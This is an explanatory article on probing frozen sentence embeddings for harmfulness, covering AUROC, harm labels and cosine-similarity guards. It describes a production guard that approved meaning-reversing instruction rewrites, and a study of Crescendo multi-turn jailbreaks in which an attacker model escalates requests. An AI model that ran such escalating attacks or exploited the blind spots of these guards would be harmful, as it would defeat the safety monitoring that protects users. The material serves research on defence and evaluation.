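# Can supervised probes on frozen sentence embeddings detect harmfulness?

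## Sentence embeddings, probes and what counts as chance

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that represents a whole text. A neural network called a sentence encoder computes it, and the list has the same length whether the text is three words or three paragraphs long. Embeddings became popular because comparing two of them takes very little computation. Reimers and Gurevych (2019) report in *Sentence-BERT* that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences takes about 65 hours if a network processes every pair jointly, and about 5 seconds if it embeds each sentence once and a program compares the results.

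A company that runs a chatbot could also use embeddings to block harmful messages. It would embed every message, train a small classifier, called a *probe*, on messages that people have labelled harmful or harmless, and block any message that scores too high. Training takes little compute because it changes only the probe and leaves the encoder as it is. Whether the probe detects harm depends on which encoder produced the embeddings and what exactly the labels describe. Its score also has to be compared with the score a useless probe would get on the same data.

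### From a sentence to 384 numbers

The small, widely used encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 can turn a sentence such as "How many people live in Berlin?" into an embedding. Its model card, *all-MiniLM-L6-v2*, includes the code for each step and is on Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish open models.

A tokeniser first cuts the text into word pieces. Here that gives six words, the question mark and two special markers for the beginning and the end, so nine tokens. The encoder's layers then compute a vector of 384 numbers for each token. Each vector depends on the whole sentence: "live" gets different numbers here than it would in "live music". Pooling turns the nine vectors into one. This model uses mean pooling, which averages them number by number. Finally the code divides the average by its own length, so that the squares of the 384 numbers sum to one:

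$$\bar h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i, \qquad z = \frac{\bar h}{\lVert \bar h \rVert}$$

The vector $z$ is the sentence embedding. Cosine similarity, the usual measure of how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, is then their dot product. The dot product multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry and adds the results.

These steps discard some information. By default the model cuts off everything after the 256th word piece, so a harmful paragraph beyond that point has no effect on $z$, and no probe on $z$ can detect it. Scaling also removes the length of the averaged vector, which can carry information. Klubička and Kelleher (2022), in *Probing with Noise*, found that the length of averaged GloVe vectors, an older kind of embedding that gives each word one fixed vector, weakly encodes sentence length.

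Pooling alone does not produce a useful embedding. Reimers and Gurevych took BERT, a general-purpose language network from 2018, and tested how well the cosine similarity of its outputs matched human ratings of sentence similarity. On a scale where 100 is perfect rank agreement, averaged BERT vectors scored 54.8 and the vector of the start marker scored 29.2. Averaged GloVe vectors, which ignore context, scored 61.3. After further training on sentence pairs, the same BERT architecture scored 74.9.

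### What contrastive training pulls together

The further training that all-MiniLM-L6-v2 received is contrastive. Its makers describe the method in Hugging Face's *Train a Sentence Embedding Model with 1 Billion Training Pairs*. A batch contains $n$ pairs $(a_i, p_i)$ of texts that belong together, such as the Berlin question and "Around 3.5 million people live in Berlin". For each $a_i$ the model has to pick out the right partner from all the $p_j$ in the batch, and training lowers this loss:

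$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{\exp(C\cos(a_i,p_i))}{\sum_{j}\exp(C\cos(a_i,p_j))}$$

The numerator rewards closeness between true partners, and the denominator penalises closeness to the partners from other pairs, so "The capital of France is Paris" moves away from the Berlin question. The constant $C$, typically 20, is needed because cosines only range from −1 to 1. The batches for this model held 1,024 pairs. If the true partner had cosine 1 and the other 1,023 candidates had cosine 0, the true partner would get a probability of only about 0.3% with $C=1$, but practically 100% with $C=20$. Training works better when some wrong candidates are hard to tell apart from the right one, for example "What is the capital of France?" and "What is the capital of the US?".

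Which texts the embedding space places close together depends on which texts were paired in training. The model card lists 1.17 billion pairs. About 62% come from Reddit comments. Most of the rest match scientific papers with papers they cite, questions with duplicate questions, titles with bodies, and questions with answers. None of these sources pairs texts because they share a mood or because both are dangerous. Naser Moghadasi (2026), in *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, argues that such training actively removes sentiment from the distances, because "this film is superb" and "this film is dreadful" agree in topic, syntax and register, and differ in one word. This argument is about the training objective and is hard to prove from finished models, but it gives a reason not to expect distances to reflect harmfulness without training for it.

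### Probes, and what "frozen" rules out

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the term for small linear classifiers that they attached to the layers of image-recognition networks. They compared them to thermometers: the instrument takes a reading and leaves the patient alone. For a yes-or-no property and an embedding $z$, a linear probe is

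$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w \cdot z + b), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The probe is an ordinary logistic regression. It multiplies each of the 384 numbers in the embedding by a weight from $w$, adds the products and a constant $b$, and converts the sum into a probability. A sum of 0 gives 0.5, a sum of 2 gives 0.88, and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. Training finds the 385 values in $w$ and $b$ that make the probabilities best fit the labelled examples. Because this optimisation problem is convex, training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

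Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights, and its strength can change the probe's direction, so two papers that both report "a linear probe" may have used rather different directions. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) gives an example, using internal vectors of language models. With 100 examples per class, every penalty setting looked nearly perfect in cross-validation, but the heaviest penalty reduced the probe to a score along the line from one class average to the other (the cosine between the probe's direction and that line was at least 0.999). The paper therefore breaks ties between settings by a fixed rule.

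A small nonlinear probe puts one hidden layer in between:

$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(v \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(Wz + c) + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, which lets the probe use combinations such as "large in this coordinate, but only if small in that one". Klubička and Kelleher used 100 hidden units. On a 384-number embedding, that means 38,601 trainable values instead of 385, enough to memorise a small training set, so only the probe's score on examples kept out of training counts. Even if that score is good, the probe may have learned a word that goes with the property rather than the property itself, and separate control tests are needed to tell which.

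"Frozen" means that the encoder's weights do not change while the probe trains. Training updates only the probe's $w$ and $b$, whereas fine-tuning also updates the encoder and so changes the embedding to suit the task. The probe's labels therefore do not affect what information a frozen embedding contains. By the data processing inequality, a score computed only from the embedding cannot carry more information about the text than the embedding does. Two texts with the same embedding get the same score from any given probe.

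Even when the embeddings are frozen, the probe is trained on labels, sometimes thousands of them, and part of its final score comes from that training.

### Present, readable, close

Saying that an embedding "captures" a property can mean that the information is somewhere in the vector, that a linear probe can recover it, or that texts sharing the property lie close together. The information can be present without a linear probe being able to recover it, and a linear probe can recover it even when texts sharing the property don't lie close together.

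Alain and Bengio distinguish between containing information and presenting it in a usable form. They compare a picture of a lion printed as an image with the same picture printed as raw bytes. The bytes contain at least as much information, but only the image would help someone recognize a lion. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, they found that a linear probe on the raw pixels got 99% of test images wrong, while a probe on the last block of layers got 31% wrong. Deeper layers cannot contain more information about the picture than the pixels do, but they hold it in a form that a weighted sum can use. A linear probe can fail even with only two coordinates. If a property holds exactly when both have the same sign, no weighted sum of the two can separate the cases, though a small nonlinear probe does it easily.

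Requiring texts that share an attribute to be close together is stricter than requiring a probe to separate them by that attribute. *Perceptual Reality Transformer* (2025) illustrates this with a toy vector $z = (u, \epsilon a)$, where $u$ is a long block of coordinates for content and $a$ is the attribute, equal to 1 or −1. Let $u$ have length one and let $\epsilon$ be 0.1. Two texts with identical content and opposite attributes then have a cosine similarity of 0.98, while two texts that share the attribute but whose content vectors have a cosine of 0.5 have a similarity of about 0.50. A nearest-neighbour search choosing between these matches would return the text with the wrong attribute. Yet a probe that puts weight 50 on the last coordinate and zero on the rest gives probabilities of 0.993 when $a = 1$ and 0.007 when $a = -1$.

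Stretching that last coordinate tenfold lowers the cosine between the two opposite texts from 0.98 to 0, but a probe with a weight of 5 instead of 50 gives exactly the same probabilities as before. Training can adjust a probe's weights to the scale of each coordinate, whereas cosine similarity has no weights to adjust. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) makes the general point that any invertible linear map preserves the information in the vectors but can change their cosine similarities.

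In real encoders, the gap between what a probe can recover and what distance reflects is very wide for sentiment but modest for physical measurements. In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026), replacing cosine similarity with a linear probe raised the rank correlation with true physical relationships from 0.447 to 0.514 for one multilingual encoder and from 0.373 to 0.397 for another. In *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, Nastase and Merlo (2025) also found that distance was a poor guide to what a probe could recover. They represented each sentence by two vectors, the average over its tokens and the vector of the start marker, and tested both on 216 linguistic tasks. The two vectors were almost at right angles in Electra and DeBERTa but performed about equally well, while in RoBERTa they were close together but performed very differently.

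### Sentence embeddings are not hidden states

Much of the research on harm probes uses hidden states from a language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, rather than embeddings from a sentence encoder. Hidden states are the vectors the model computes at each layer for each token as it processes text. They look like embeddings, and papers sometimes call them that, but the difference matters here.

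A language model learns to predict the next token, and a chat model gets further training in how to respond, often including when to refuse. We have some reason, then, to expect a chat model to represent whether a request is dangerous, and less reason to expect this of an encoder trained to match questions with answers.

A sentence encoder has one output, but a language model produces a vector for every layer and token, so the researcher also has to choose which to use. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, took the largest value of each coordinate across a request's tokens and picked the layer by its score on separate data, which gave layer 10 for one model and layer 47 for another. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, averaged the last layer's token vectors. The last layer may not be the best choice, because linear probes tend to work best on middle layers,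 according to Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. In one 28-layer model, the 15th layer worked best.

Lee and colleagues conclude that a statement such as "harm is linearly readable" can't be judged true or false without specifying the model, the location in the model, the exact property and the dataset. Their best example is a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished black stones from white ones with 62 to 75% accuracy, but reached 99% when the researchers relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours" from the view of the player to move. Lee and colleagues also caution that a probe can show that a property is readable from a hidden state, but not that the model relies on it when writing its answer.

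Some results carry over between related models. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on base models from four families, then applied them to two descendants of each, a distilled reasoning model and a chat model. The direction that marked harm had rotated by up to 35 degrees, but the probes still ranked requests about as well as before. A sentence encoder is not a descendant of this kind, and a probe with 2,048 weights, fitted to a hidden state, cannot be applied to a 384-dimensional embedding, so researchers have to train and test a new one. Kadadekar's study is useful because it trains and tests separate probes on two sentence encoders (384 and 768 dimensions) and two language models (896 and 2,048 dimensions), using the same responses and labels.

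### AUROC, accuracy and chance

Most of these studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with a tie counting as half.

Suppose a probe scores three harmful texts 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three harmless texts 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each harmful text with each harmless one gives nine comparisons, and a 1 marks each comparison in which the harmful text scores higher.

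| | Harmless 0.7 | Harmless 0.3 | Harmless 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Seven wins out of nine give an AUROC of 0.78. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a score unrelated to the label gives 0.5 on average. If the probe's scores all changed sign, every win would become a loss and the AUROC would be 2/9, or 0.22. An AUROC reliably below 0.5 therefore means that the score carries signal but ranks in the wrong direction. For example, *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) reports 0.416, significantly below chance, for a rule-based counter of propositions on pairs of equal-length texts.

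Calling a probe reliable requires comparing its score with chance. Three harmful and three harmless texts can be ranked in 20 possible orders, and four of those give an AUROC of 7/9 or better, so a useless probe would do at least as well as the one above a fifth of the time. Luck has less effect with thousands of examples, but it still has some, so careful studies measure chance on their own data as well as assuming it is 0.5. Klubička and Kelleher trained probes on random vectors, 50 times per task, and got averages within about 0.001 of 0.5. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) uses shuffled labels and gets 0.500. By comparison, on hidden states of the model Llama-3.1-8B, a vote among nearest neighbours reached 0.771 and a linear probe reached 0.972. Kadadekar calls a result equivalent to chance only if its whole 95% interval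 lies between 0.45 and 0.55.

The chance level for accuracy, the share of correct decisions, depends on the class balance. One of Kadadekar's test sets comes from Aegis 2.0, a safety dataset, and contains 265 safe and 683 unsafe responses. A rule that always answers "unsafe" is right 72% of the time. Another test set, from PKU-SafeRLHF, has 1,743 of each, so the same rule is right 50% of the time. An accuracy of 70% is therefore worse than this rule on Aegis but clearly better on PKU-SafeRLHF. AUROC avoids this problem because a constant answer ties every comparison between a safe and an unsafe response, which gives a score of exactly 0.5 on both sets.

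AUROC has a limitation too, because it doesn't measure how a probe performs at any particular threshold. In the small example, blocking every text that scores above 0.5 stops one harmless text and lets one harmful text through, and no threshold classifies all six texts correctly.

### What a harm label describes

The words of a text are enough to determine some of its properties, such as its length or whether it mentions Berlin. Harmfulness is a *higher-order* property, meaning that it also depends on intent, context or consequences. Schwarz writes the label as $H = h(T, I, C)$, where $T$ is the text of a request, $I$ the intention behind it and $C$ the context, including who is asking and with what authorisation. In his malware example, an authorised incident-response team analysing a malicious program and a criminal adapting it for an attack may use much the same vocabulary but should get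 opposite responses.

An embedding is computed from $T$ alone, so if the criminal and the analyst type the same sentence, a frozen encoder returns the same vector and a probe returns the same score. If half of the people who send that sentence are criminals, any fixed decision about it will be wrong half the time, and a larger encoder will not help. This problem mostly doesn't show up in datasets, because labellers can't see the sender's intent either. Schwarz states that his labels apply to the request as expressed and leave aside hidden intent and real authorisation. High performance on such labels means that the probe's output matches people's reading of the text, which is useful but not the same as detecting bad intentions.

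The word "harmful" can also describe either a request or a response. "Write a program that locks a hospital's files and demands payment" is a harmful request even if the chatbot safely declines, and Schwarz's dataset would label it so. If someone asks how to clean a bathroom faster and the chatbot recommends mixing bleach with ammonia, which gives off toxic gas, the request is innocent but the response is harmful. BeaverTails, a public dataset of questions and answers, has human labels for the responses. *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics* (2026) notes that the violations in BeaverTails lie only in the responses, and runs separate tests on embeddings of prompts, of responses and of both together. A probe trained on one kind of label and tested on the other may fail simply because the labels describe different things.

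"Harmful" may also describe an outcome. One reader might follow the cleaning advice in a windowless room and end up in hospital, while another knows better and closes the chat, yet the response and its embedding are the same in both cases. A probe could at most estimate from the embedding how often advice like this ends badly, and training it to do that would require records of what people did next.

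## What distance and rank between embeddings measure

Anyone can compute the distance between two frozen sentence embeddings by arithmetic, without labels or training, and everyone gets the same number. A harm label comes from people who read the text and judged it, and the 384 numbers in the embedding do not determine their judgment. Since embeddings give distance perfectly by definition, it would be unfair to judge harm detection against that result. Experiments need to test whether distance tracks any property that people care about.

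For embeddings of length one, cosine similarity determines the ordinary straight-line distance:

$$\lVert u - v \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,(u \cdot v)$$

A cosine of 0.95 corresponds to a distance of 0.32, a cosine of 0.60 to 0.89, and a cosine of 0 to 1.41. A higher cosine always means a shorter distance, so sorting a text's neighbours by either measure gives the same order. Rank is a text's position in that order, for example third closest out of a thousand. It carries less information than distance, because the closest text has rank one whether its cosine is 0.95 or 0.30.

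A more elaborate distance measure doesn't necessarily add information. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, examined a program that moved finished embeddings into hyperbolic space, a curved geometry, and ranked texts by their distance there. All the embeddings had length one, so they landed at the same radius, where hyperbolic distance rises with ordinary distance. The ranking therefore stayed the same, as it would for any embeddings of equal length. Hyperbolic geometry can still help when the encoder is trained in it.

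### What a probe can compute from two embeddings

Cosine similarity compares two texts, whereas the probes described so far read one. The obvious way to train a probe on pairs is to place the two embeddings end to end, which gives 768 numbers. A linear probe then computes

$$s = w_1 \cdot u + w_2 \cdot v + b$$

No term in this score depends on both texts, so no choice of weights can make it compute the dot product. For an embedding $e$ and its opposite $-e$, the pairs $(e, e)$ and $(-e, -e)$ have a cosine of 1, and the pairs $(e, -e)$ and $(-e, e)$ have a cosine of −1. The probe's scores add up to $2b$ for the two similar pairs and also for the two dissimilar pairs, because all the other terms cancel. The probe therefore cannot score both similar pairs above both dissimilar ones.

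Multiplying the two embeddings entry by entry solves the problem. A linear probe on those 384 products computes

$$s = \sum_i w_i\,u_i v_i + b$$

When every weight is 1 and $b$ is 0, this score is exactly the cosine similarity. Training can also find other weights, which make the score a cosine that counts some coordinates more than others. If a probe on the end-to-end vectors fails to predict similarity, the cause is the form of the probe, because its inputs determine the similarity exactly.

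Unlike cosine, the end-to-end probe can measure how far the second text lies from the first along one chosen direction. If $w_2 = w$ and $w_1 = -w$, its score becomes $w \cdot (v - u)$ plus a constant. This measurement would be useful if adding "not" to a text always shifted its embedding in roughly the same direction.

*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found such a shift in the text embeddings of vision-language models, which place pictures and captions in one space. The difference between the embeddings of "not X" and "X" was 31% as long as an embedding, and the differences for separate concepts had an average pairwise cosine of 0.62. If both embeddings have length one, a shift of 0.31 leaves their cosine at about 0.95, so a similarity threshold would hardly separate them. Using the shift to rank pictures without the concept above pictures with it gave an AUROC of 0.70, which shows that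 the encoder does represent negation, though the signal is modest.

### Separating wording from meaning

Software that runs AI agents often uses cosine similarity to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. Frias audited several such checks. One compares an instruction with a rewritten version and raises an alarm if their cosine falls below 0.60. Another, in the LlamaIndex library, accepts an answer as correct if its cosine with a reference answer reaches 0.80. A filter in the LangChain library discards documents as redundant at a cosine of 0.95.

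These checks can fail because reversing an instruction often takes one word, while restating it faithfully can replace nearly all of them. Frias measures shared wording with the Jaccard index, the number of distinct words that two texts share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. Changing "Withhold" to "Administer" in "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" reverses the instruction, but the two versions share 10 of 12 distinct words, an index of 0.83. "Anyone whose chest feels tight should not get the trial medication" keeps the original meaning but shares only 2 of 20 distinct words with the original, an index of 0.10. In Frias's test data, natural reversals averaged about 0.72 and full restatements about 0.06.

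He built a test set with four kinds of pairs to separate wording from meaning. The made-up examples below each pair the original drug instruction with a variant.

| | High word overlap | Low word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | Withhold the study drug from any participant who mentions chest tightness | Anyone whose chest feels tight should not get the trial medication |
| Opposite decision | Administer the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness | People whose chest feels tight should still get the trial medication |

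The real test set has two tasks. The first is to decide whether two hypotheses are distinct, and the second is to decide whether a rewritten instruction still respects a constraint. Each task has ten original sentences with four variants each, for 80 pairs in total. For every original, the procedure matched word overlap between same-decision and opposite-decision variants. This matching used no encoder, so encoder scores could not influence the choice of sentences. Frias then computed cosines with nine encoder configurations from seven models.

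Among pairs with the same decision status, all nine configurations separated high-overlap from low-overlap pairs almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.975 to 1.000. They separated same-decision from opposite-decision pairs of similar overlap less well, with an AUROC of 0.440 to 0.815 and a median of 0.740 on one task and 0.728 on the other. The configuration that the audited guard used in production scored 0.535 and 0.440, which is about chance.

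The near-perfect AUROCs for wording depend partly on how different Frias made the two groups, whose Jaccard indices were about 0.64 to 0.68 apart. When he compared groups only 0.08 to 0.16 apart, the AUROC for wording fell to between 0.62 and 0.93, with medians of about 0.72 and 0.74, close to the medians for the decision. Cosine responds to both wording and meaning, and the larger difference tends to affect it more. In natural edits, the difference in wording is usually large.

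Some encoders did much better than others. The comparison that matters most to a guard is between reversals and faithful paraphrases with equally high word overlap. The openly available encoders bge and mxbai did best on it. Bge reached an AUROC of 0.900 on one task and 0.790 on the other, and mxbai reached 0.895 and 0.820. These estimates are very uncertain because there were only ten pairs on each side, and the 95% interval for the 0.900 runs from 0.73 to 1.00. Still, 8 of the 18 comparisons of this kind were reliably above chance, so embeddings can capture a reversal.

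### How a test set can turn the result upside down

Someone writing a test set for such a guard will probably use one-word reversals as the bad examples and full restatements as the good ones. Frias simulated this by using only those two kinds of pair from his own data, ten of each per task. Across nine configurations and two tasks, the AUROC was exactly 0.000 in 13 of the 18 results and at most 0.040 in the other five.

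An AUROC of 0.000 means that in all 100 comparisons the reversal had a higher cosine with the original than the faithful restatement did. The same encoders had reached up to 0.815 on the balanced test. As a simplified example of how both results can be true, suppose unrelated wording and opposite decisions give a cosine of 0.70, high word overlap adds 0.25, and agreeing on the decision adds 0.03.

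| | High word overlap | Low word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Opposite decision | 0.95 | 0.70 |

Within each column, the pair with the same decision scores higher, so the AUROC is 1. The naive test set compares the bottom-left cell (0.95) with the top-right cell (0.73), which gives an AUROC of 0. Both tests use the same encoder and differ only in the choice of pairs. Other causes can also push a score below chance, but here the reversal comes entirely from the link between wording and label in the test data.

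Frias made this mistake himself. He compared reversals with restatements of the same original sentence and found that reversals moved the embedding less in all 180 cases, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. For a while he treated this as a headline result. A later review pointed out that the reversals shared most of their words with the original, while the restatements shared almost none. When wording was matched, reversals moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 cases. The 180 cases are therefore poor evidence about what the encoder can represent, but they still describe what a guard is likely to receive in practice, because people do write reversals and restatements this way.

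Even when two edits both leave nearly all of a sentence's words in place, cosine can score one that reverses the meaning above one that barely affects it. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with the sentence encoder SONAR, using a long sentence which states that additional funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a cosine of 0.96, while negating the sentence gave 0.98. One example cannot show how often this happens.

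### A guard that approved everything

Frias tested the production guard on 56 rewrites that changed the meaning of an instruction, and it raised no alarm for any of them. Their cosines with the originals ran from 0.832 to 0.9997, all far above the alarm threshold of 0.60. One rewrite changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and had a cosine of 0.9608. The distance between those two instructions was 0.28, and an alarm would have required a distance of 0.89.

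The guard also approved all 15 of the test's faithful rewrites, whose cosines ranged from 0.869 to 0.993. Because it approved every rewrite, bad or faithful, its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of bad rewrites it stopped and the share of faithful rewrites it let through) was 50%.

A threshold of 0.60 was too low for these texts, but raising it would not have helped much, because the cosines of good and bad rewrites overlap. Even when Frias picked the best threshold on the test data itself, balanced accuracy reached only 57.3% on one set of rewrites and 55.0% on the other. Negation was among the easier changes to detect, yet its AUROC was still a little below chance (0.433 and 0.442). AUROC was 0.000 and 0.125 for weakened obligations (such as "must" changed to "should"), and 0.160 and 0.067 for changed quantities or units. A wrong dose in a clinical instruction is dangerous, and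 it may differ from the right one by a single digit.

Frias then tested three repairs on the guard's original set of rewrites and on a second set written in a separate session without access to his data or code. A score of 0.5 means chance in every row, and the last row gives AUROC.

| Repair | Original set | Separately written set |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the encoder with mxbai and keep the gate | 0.485 | 0.433 |
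| Combine cosine with word overlap | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| Use a model that reads both texts together | 0.831 | 0.533 |

Mxbai was one of the two best encoders on the balanced test, but it failed here because wording is correlated with meaning in the guard's test sets, as it is in most natural writing. The combined gate was meant to correct for this correlation, and Frias had predicted that it would pass. It worked on the original set, where faithful rewrites had Jaccard indices between 0.11 and 0.50, but the correction no longer fit the second set, where they ranged from 0.06 to 0.79. The third repair used a natural language inference model, which decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Its second result has a 95% interval from 0.36 to 0.71, so the data don't rule out some real ability.

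The balanced test has only ten pairs in each of its four groups per task, and most of the individual intervals include chance. One annotator labeled the texts, and one language model generated them under one operator, in the style of short software and clinical instructions. Frias audited only one deployed system from end to end, so the exact AUROC values could shift considerably on other data. The explanation for how a naive test set reverses the result is better supported, because it requires only that wording affects cosine more than the decision does and that reversals keep more of the original words.

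### Training an encoder to register small edits

If a one-word reversal leaves two embeddings too close together, an obvious response is to train the encoder to push them apart. Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, tried this and explain why they expected it to be costly. A search engine needs the embedding of a text to be close to the embeddings of the things it mentions. For two ideas $x_1$ and $x_2$, the best way to stay close to both is roughly to add their vectors and rescale the sum:

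$$z \approx \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\lVert z_1 + z_2 \rVert}$$

Because addition ignores order, an encoder that followed this formula exactly would give "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same embedding. Real encoders only approximate the formula, so their embeddings can reflect some word order and negation, but the more they do, the less closely they can group texts by topic.

Ralev and colleagues fine-tuned four encoders on questions and their answers. They then trained a second version of each with extra examples in which a small edit, such as adding a negation or swapping roles, had changed the meaning. The second versions did worse on search tasks from other domains, as measured by nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the first ten results. The score fell from 0.439 to 0.401 for MiniLM-L6, a small encoder with the same architecture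 as the 384-number model described earlier, and from 0.543 to 0.324, a loss of 40%, for GTE-ModernBERT-base.

In return, the encoders pushed negated sentences and reversed spatial relations further from the originals. Sentences with swapped roles remained harder to separate. The results fit the theory, although the set-up could account for part of the loss. Both versions of an encoder trained for the same amount of time, so training on small edits left less time for ordinary questions and answers.

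Comparing the texts before pooling worked better. Ralev and colleagues computed the cosine between every token of one sentence and every token of the other, and trained a small transformer on the resulting grid. This reliably separated sentences with small, meaning-changing edits from the originals when they also trained the encoder. A simpler rule, which matches each token with its most similar partner, improved search but gave the edited sentences almost the same score as identical ones. Comparing tokens requires all their vectors, which a system that stores one embedding per text no longer has.

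### The path of a conversation

Distances can also describe how a text develops. *PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026), a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, applies this to conversations in which an attacker tries to make a chatbot produce forbidden content. In these attacks, called Crescendo, the attacker starts with something harmless and builds on each answer to ask for a little more.

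They ran 7,525 such attacks, with one language model as the attacker and four models as targets. Another model judged whether the attack had succeeded. They turned every message into a vector, so that a conversation became a path $v_1, v_2, \dots, v_N$, and measured its shape. One feature is the total length of the path:

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} \lVert v_{i+1} - v_i \rVert$$

Other features include the straight-line distance from the first message to the last and the longest stretch over which a coordinate keeps falling. A classifier used these features to predict which attacks would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.991.

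Nearly all of that came from conversation length. An attack stopped as soon as it succeeded, after an average of 3.3 turns (one message from the attacker and one reply each), while every failed attack ran to the limit of eight. Removing the number of turns from the features made no difference, because every additional turn also makes the path longer.

Ozmen and Majumdar therefore kept only the conversations that reached six turns and cut each one to its first six. This left 2,926 attacks, of which 21.9% succeeded, and AUROC fell to between 0.653 and 0.700. They then removed more turns from the end and compared a logistic regression on the path features with Llama Guard 4, Meta's classifier for harmful content.

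| Turns visible | Path features, AUROC | Llama Guard, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.697 | 0.575 |
| 5 | 0.668 | 0.522 |
| 4 | 0.648 | 0.494 |
| 3 | 0.630 | 0.512 |
| 2 | 0.609 | 0.488 |

After two turns, the path still carries some information about how the attack will end, while the content classifier is at chance. Equalising the number of turns was necessary, but it leaves other explanations open. Message length still varies and may affect the distances between messages. Attacks also succeeded at very different rates against the four targets, from 48% to 81%, and the features include the targets' replies. A classifier that recognised the style of the most resistant model could therefore predict failure without learning anything about how attacks unfold.

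Keeping only long conversations also changes what the result means for a live monitor. The numbers imply that this filter kept almost all failed attacks but only about 640 of roughly 5,200 successful ones (about one in eight). It removed the quickest successes, and a live monitor couldn't apply it at the second turn, when it is still unknown whether the conversation will reach a sixth.

The comparison with Llama Guard gives the path features an advantage. The logistic regression was trained on 80% of these attacks, with success as its label, whereas Llama Guard was not trained on this task and looks for harmful content, which a Crescendo attack avoids at the start. Llama Guard's AUROC on six turns is also exactly what its precision and recall would give if it returned only a yes or no. That kind of output would give most pairs of successful and failed attacks the same score, so a graded score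 from the same classifier might have done better.

The results in the table use vectors from TF-IDF, a method that counts words and gives rare ones more weight, rather than from a neural sentence encoder. On the full six turns, a neural encoder with 4,096 dimensions scored slightly lower, with an AUROC of 0.672 against 0.700 for TF-IDF. The path may therefore reflect changes in vocabulary as much as changes in meaning. Every conversation in the study was an attack, so the results show that the features predict which attacks succeed, but not whether they can tell an attack from an ordinary conversation.

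### Texts can share a property without being close

The audits above test whether texts that are close together agree. But two vectors can also hold the same information and still be far apart. Nastase and Merlo, discussed in the previous section, found that the average of a sentence's token vectors and the vector of its start marker performed about equally well in Electra, although the two were almost at right angles. One possible explanation is that each holds the information differently and so needs a different readout.

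The test used 4,004 English sentences with 14 different sequences of noun, prepositional and verb phrases. A small network had to turn one sentence's vector into a vector resembling that of another sentence with the same sequence, after compressing its 768 numbers to five. A network trained on averaged vectors from Electra worked about as well when given Electra's start-marker vectors. The two kinds of vector therefore held the phrase structure in the same form, even though they were nearly at right angles to each other.

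This can happen when large coordinates that differ outweigh a small one that agrees, much as content outweighed the attribute in the earlier toy vector. Nastase and Merlo used raw outputs from BERT-family models and excluded encoders trained for similarity, whose training deliberately adjusts distances. Their result shows that embeddings with a low cosine can still share information, but not how often this happens in a trained sentence encoder.

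### Fitting the distance to a task

When ordinary distance mixes the wanted property with everything else, a researcher can learn a new distance from labelled examples. The technique, structural probing, began with grammar. As *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, a structural probe multiplies word vectors by a learned matrix $B$, so that the distance between two words becomes

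$$d_B(u, v)^2 = \lVert B(u - v) \rVert^2$$

Training adjusts $B$ until these squared distances match the number of steps between the words in the sentence's grammatical tree. The matrix can stretch directions that matter for grammar and flatten those that don't.

Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *Investigating semantic subspaces of Transformer sentence embeddings through linear structural probing*, applied the idea to whole sentences. They took sentence vectors from the layers of general language models, without training the models further, and learned a projection in which distances between sentences fit human similarity ratings. RoBERTa's vectors matched the ratings best, ahead of those from much larger models such as Llama-13B and OPT-66B. Most models needed no more than 64 dimensions.

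Nikolaev and Padó also tested natural language inference. In one version of the task, the learned distance had to place a sentence closer to one that follows from it than to one that contradicts it, so guessing would be right half the time. The best models reached 93.9% on the SNLI dataset and 91.4% on MNLI, but only 70.1% on ANLI, whose items people wrote to mislead models. In another version, which judged pairs of sentences by their cosine after projection, the best result on SNLI dropped to 77.3%. A linear map can therefore place consequences closer than contradictions, but its success depends heavily on the dataset and on how the researcher poses the task. They suspect that individual words explain some of these differences.

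Unlike a fixed distance, a learned distance has weights fitted to labels, so it can overfit like any other probe. For example, projecting RoBERTa-large's 1,024-dimensional vectors to 64 dimensions takes 65,536 weights.

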